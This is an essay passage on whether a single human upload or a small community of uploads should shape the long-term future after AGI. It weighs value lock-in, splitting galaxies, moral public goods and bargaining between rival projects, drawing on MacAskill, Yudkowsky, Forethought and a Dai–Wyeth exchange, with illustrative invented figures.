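One of his reasons is that rulers can use short-term power to gain long-term power. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then for the forty after that. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period (an invented figure), and each period is twice as long as the last. It would then have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If it also halved the risk with each new period, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

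### What uploads would add

Uploads don't age, so they need no successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. An uploaded dictator would therefore also need loyal copies to prevent coups.

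Saved copies of Hanna would judge her later versions. A copy from her first day as an upload could catch cruelty in her successors, but it could also preserve her prejudices. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing Americans in 1800 what their country would be like in 2000. The abolitionists would have been glad to see that slavery had ended, but he thought most of them would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people.

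Uploads are worse at carrying out a fixed set of values. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy might pursue its own happiness at the others' expense. Human values also drift, so an upload could make its rule permanent while its values kept changing. After 10,000 years, Hanna might have lost the decency that made people choose her, and nobody would be able to remove her.

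Hanna could try to prevent this by editing herself so that her values never changed. MacAskill expects that people who can edit their own minds will sometimes lock in their values for worse reasons. A religious zealot might choose a faith that no evidence could shake, and ordinary people might make similar edits to prove that they hate whatever their community hates. Even if Hanna only wanted to protect her compassion, she might also make her opinion of promise-breakers permanent.

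### Doubts about lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replied that an earlier version of MacAskill's argument depends on a power that somehow keeps its values stable, takes over, and imposes its will everywhere forever. He thought only a sudden explosion in one machine's abilities might produce such a power, and he considers that unlikely. He added that even this power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. People would still have to live under it until then.

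MacAskill's 2025 essay describes how an early choice could become permanent even without a single ruler. If defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, every group can keep whatever it holds. He thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case the first groups to settle them could own them indefinitely.

Early values would also matter less if careful moral thinking led everyone to the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues accepted this possibility, but early values would still matter under a regime that refused to do that thinking.

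### One person's opinions or a group's bargain

None of these authors compares a lone upload with a community, but their arguments suggest that the two would make different things permanent.

If Hanna were the only upload, she would lock in her opinions, including those she doesn't know she has. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, which a dictator never has to do. On the other hand, if Hanna did change her mind, she could change the law immediately.

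A community might make a bargain permanent. Suppose the religious and atheist members of the eleven distrust each other, so they divide the world into provinces and build an AI to enforce the borders forever. The terms would depend on who had the most leverage when they made the deal. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online discussion from March 2026, considers a similar choice between countries. The paper it discusses suggests that keeping even two different systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and trade. A commenter was more worried that rivals would take war and threats into space, and preferred an early deal in which the United States and China build one superintelligence together.

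Deadlock could also make a community's early choice permanent. If changing a rule takes all eleven votes, one member can preserve a rule that the other ten regret. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in his own plan and wrote that compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He wanted the first system to avoid irreversible steps.

A community's membership could also become permanent. If eleven uploads never die and vote on new members, they might never admit any, and a million years later those eleven people from the early days of uploading could still rule the world.

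MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends laws that lapse unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join, and started negotiating permanent terms five years later. MacAskill suggests the time limit could be in calendar years or in subjective time. For fast uploads, calendar years would work better, as they would for the wait before new copies could vote.

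Expiry dates on laws would do little to restrain a lone upload, who could renew anything she liked. In a community, their effect would depend on the voting rule. If renewal took all eleven votes and each member had an independent 5% chance of objecting (an invented figure), a good law would have only a 57% chance of surviving each renewal. With a simple majority, it would almost always survive.

### Dividing the world

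A community could avoid some arguments by dividing up the world's resources and letting each member use their share as they like. Whether this is better than having one ruler depends on how much good someone can do with only a share of those resources.

Suppose a future in which good people control everything is worth 1 and one in which they control nothing is worth 0. A lone ruler has an 80% chance of having good values. In the community, exactly 80% of the members have good values, and everyone gets an equal share. All these figures are invented:

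| How value depends on the share that good people control | Lone ruler | Community |
|---|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to the share | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It follows the square root of the share | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Anything under a 90% share is worthless | 0.8 | 0 |

The ruler's score never changes, because either all of the resources serve good ends or none do. The community scores higher when the first resources matter most, since good people could then achieve most of what they want with 80% of the resources, but it scores lower when a good future needs nearly everything to go right.

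In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people would be happy with a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, both might get almost everything they wanted. But people's wants may be harder to combine if, for example, someone wants ever more shrines to their own image, or more galaxies than their rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill also estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of their investment income, so great wealth may not make uploads generous.

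The comparison changes if bad members use their share to cause suffering. Let h be the harm that bad people would do if they controlled everything. If harm and good are both proportional to the share held by the people who do them, the ruler and the community both score 0.8 − 0.2h. When h is 10, both score −1.2, which is worse than an empty world. But with one ruler there is an 80% chance that nobody gets tortured, while dividing the world among these members guarantees that somebody does.

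If even a little cruelty does a lot of harm, dividing the world can be worse on average too. If good and harm both grow with the square root of the share of the world, the community scores 0.89 − 0.45h and the ruler scores 0.8 − 0.2h, so the community is worse once h is above about 0.4.

The good members could do much better by banning torture everywhere and enforcing the ban, which would give the community the scores in the table. But they would have to care enough to do it. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might really be nice. The rest might vote to let anyone do whatever they liked with their own computers, including creating innocent minds to torture, because the rule wouldn't harm the voters themselves.

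Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises two further problems. A group might threaten to create something other groups hate unless those groups hand over resources, and might sometimes carry out the threat. A majority could also mistakenly ban the best things in life, much as most rich countries have banned psychedelic drugs that some people would count among the greatest pleasures they could buy.

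The eleven could instead keep the world undivided and decide everything by majority vote. If each member independently had an 80% chance of being good, the chance of a good majority would be about 99%. Dividing the world gives up much of this protection. It also makes members who would be outvoted safer, which may be why they would insist on it.

### Why eleven may be too few

Sharing power might also encourage people to put resources into things they all value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person most wants to fill their own galaxy with simulations of themselves, but they also value a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much, whoever owns it. Acting separately, they would all choose the simulations. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each person would have a million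 galaxies they value a thousandth as much, and so be 1,000 times better off.

A lone ruler with these values would fill every galaxy with herself, and eleven members would each do the same with their own share. By cooperating, they could create eleven times as many galaxies of happy civilisations as one member could alone, but each member values such a galaxy only a thousandth as much as one filled with herself. They would cooperate only if they valued it at least an eleventh as much. Forethought tentatively considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, in which case cooperation would require sharing power among at least that many people.

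They would also need taxes or some other way to stop people from keeping their own galaxies while enjoying everyone else's generosity. The argument also fails for some kinds of people, such as those who always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on good causes and so would not give more if others matched them.

### Mistakes with whole galaxies

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised some of these worries about Cole Wyeth's plan to upload a fairly large number of people. Dai feared that people might do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, or do something harmless but far less good than they could have done. An upload might never work out what it ought to want, because the problem was too hard for a human mind or because the upload wasn't interested.

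Wyeth also feared that terrible things could happen, but thought good government among the uploads could prevent them. He admitted that humanity's record is poor, since we have laws against cruelty to animals but still allow factory farming. Surveillance might be easier among uploads, but suffering could occur on a much larger scale.

He was much less worried about waste. He would accept losing 10% or 20% of what the universe could offer, because his aim was to stop AI from killing everyone. He also doubted that the loss would be that large, since most of what he wanted had diminishing returns, as in the square-root row of the table. And he didn't believe there were "correct" values that anyone could miss. Dai replied that the absence of correct values would make the situation more troubling, because even a simple aim like not dying is hard to define when it is unclear, for example, whether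 someone survives if only their copy does.

A community could contain several people with mistaken values and still produce a very good future if Wyeth is right about diminishing returns. But if Dai is right that there may be moral facts most people would miss, adding members helps only if some of them find those facts and the others either listen or leave them free to act. Wyeth's plan relied partly on this, since he expected that any uploads who worked out their values could prosper even if others never did.

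Dai preferred to pause AI until people understood how to solve philosophical problems reliably, and then to build an AI that was very good at solving them. He considered uploading carefully chosen people "somewhat ok" but a lot scarier, partly because power might corrupt them. Wyeth thought a pause was unlikely to last that long, because computers keep getting cheaper.

### Deliberating before acting

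A project could ask its uploads to finish thinking before doing anything else. Fast uploads could do this without making the rest of the world wait long.

An older online debate considered a similar plan, in which a group of people deliberate in a sealed, well-protected place while an AI looks after the resources they will eventually control. A critic said the group would have to be good enough to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, and patient enough not to use their power before then. The critic also asked how many would vote to go back in for another hundred years if they hadn't finished after the first hundred. The plan's defender thought many would, if the place was comfortable and could gradually grow into a small city and then a small country.

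Even among patient people, a majority could eventually vote to stop thinking and start ruling. If the chance of this were 10% in each subjective century (an invented figure), they would have a 35% chance of still deliberating after 1,000 subjective years, but only a 0.5% chance after 5,000.

They might also finish and then keep the power. Dai asked Wyeth why the first uploads would upload anyone else once they were in charge. Wyeth couldn't guarantee that they would, but said he would try to upload many more people and would not make himself a singleton. Other uploads might sincerely intend the same and still find good reasons to stay in charge. MacAskill points out that power helps people protect whatever they value, and they may think it reckless to risk a successor with worse values. For example, Hanna could conclude after 1,000 years of thought that everyone should have a vote, but still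 withhold it on the grounds that they weren't ready.

It would be safer if the uploads could only deliberate and make recommendations, while people outside controlled the computers and decided what to do. Good advice might sound absurd to those people, though. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the problem to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future a superintelligence was about to create and could answer only yes or no. This would let the judge prevent a disaster without being able to take over. But it would mean trusting one person not to reject a good future merely because it was strange.

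### Reasons to fight over who goes first

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and to act only where those wishes agreed. One reason he included everyone was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He thought the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no bigger say than anyone else.

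Yudkowsky illustrated this with imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a safe superintelligence and afraid of making a terrible moral mistake. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist with the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. They need advice that each side would accept from the other, such as not trusting their present opinions and taking the whole world's wishes into account. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow that advice himself.

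A project that uploaded only Hanna would fail this test. Her friends might call her the best person for the job, but a rival project could say the same about its own candidate, and neither could offer a rule for choosing that the other would accept. Everyone who expected to lose out with her in power would have a reason to sabotage the project or race to finish first, even if she were kind. A lottery open to the whole world would be fairer, but seven or eight billion people would still live under one winner's values.

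A community gives more people a stake in its success, though eleven seats can't represent every country or religion. A community would be more acceptable if its members had to answer to people outside it, or if their authority expired before they could make it permanent. Any group of uploads would still find it hard to pass Yudkowsky's test, because scans come from particular people. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that Yudkowsky's own plan discounted the political struggle over AI that would take place before any superintelligence existed.

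Rivals might still share power out of self-interest. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values can often expect to get more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. Suppose two equally strong projects would destroy 20% of the world's resources by fighting (another invented figure). Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, for an expected share of 40%, compared with 50% from an equal split. If the value of a share is its square root, the fight is worth 0.45 to each side and the split is worth 0.71.

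MacAskill makes the same point about the United States and China. He thinks 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. A country that agreed would have good reason to offer its rivals seats in a community of uploads, even if it expected to win the race. But the rivals would have to believe they would keep their seats after the uploads became more powerful than any government.
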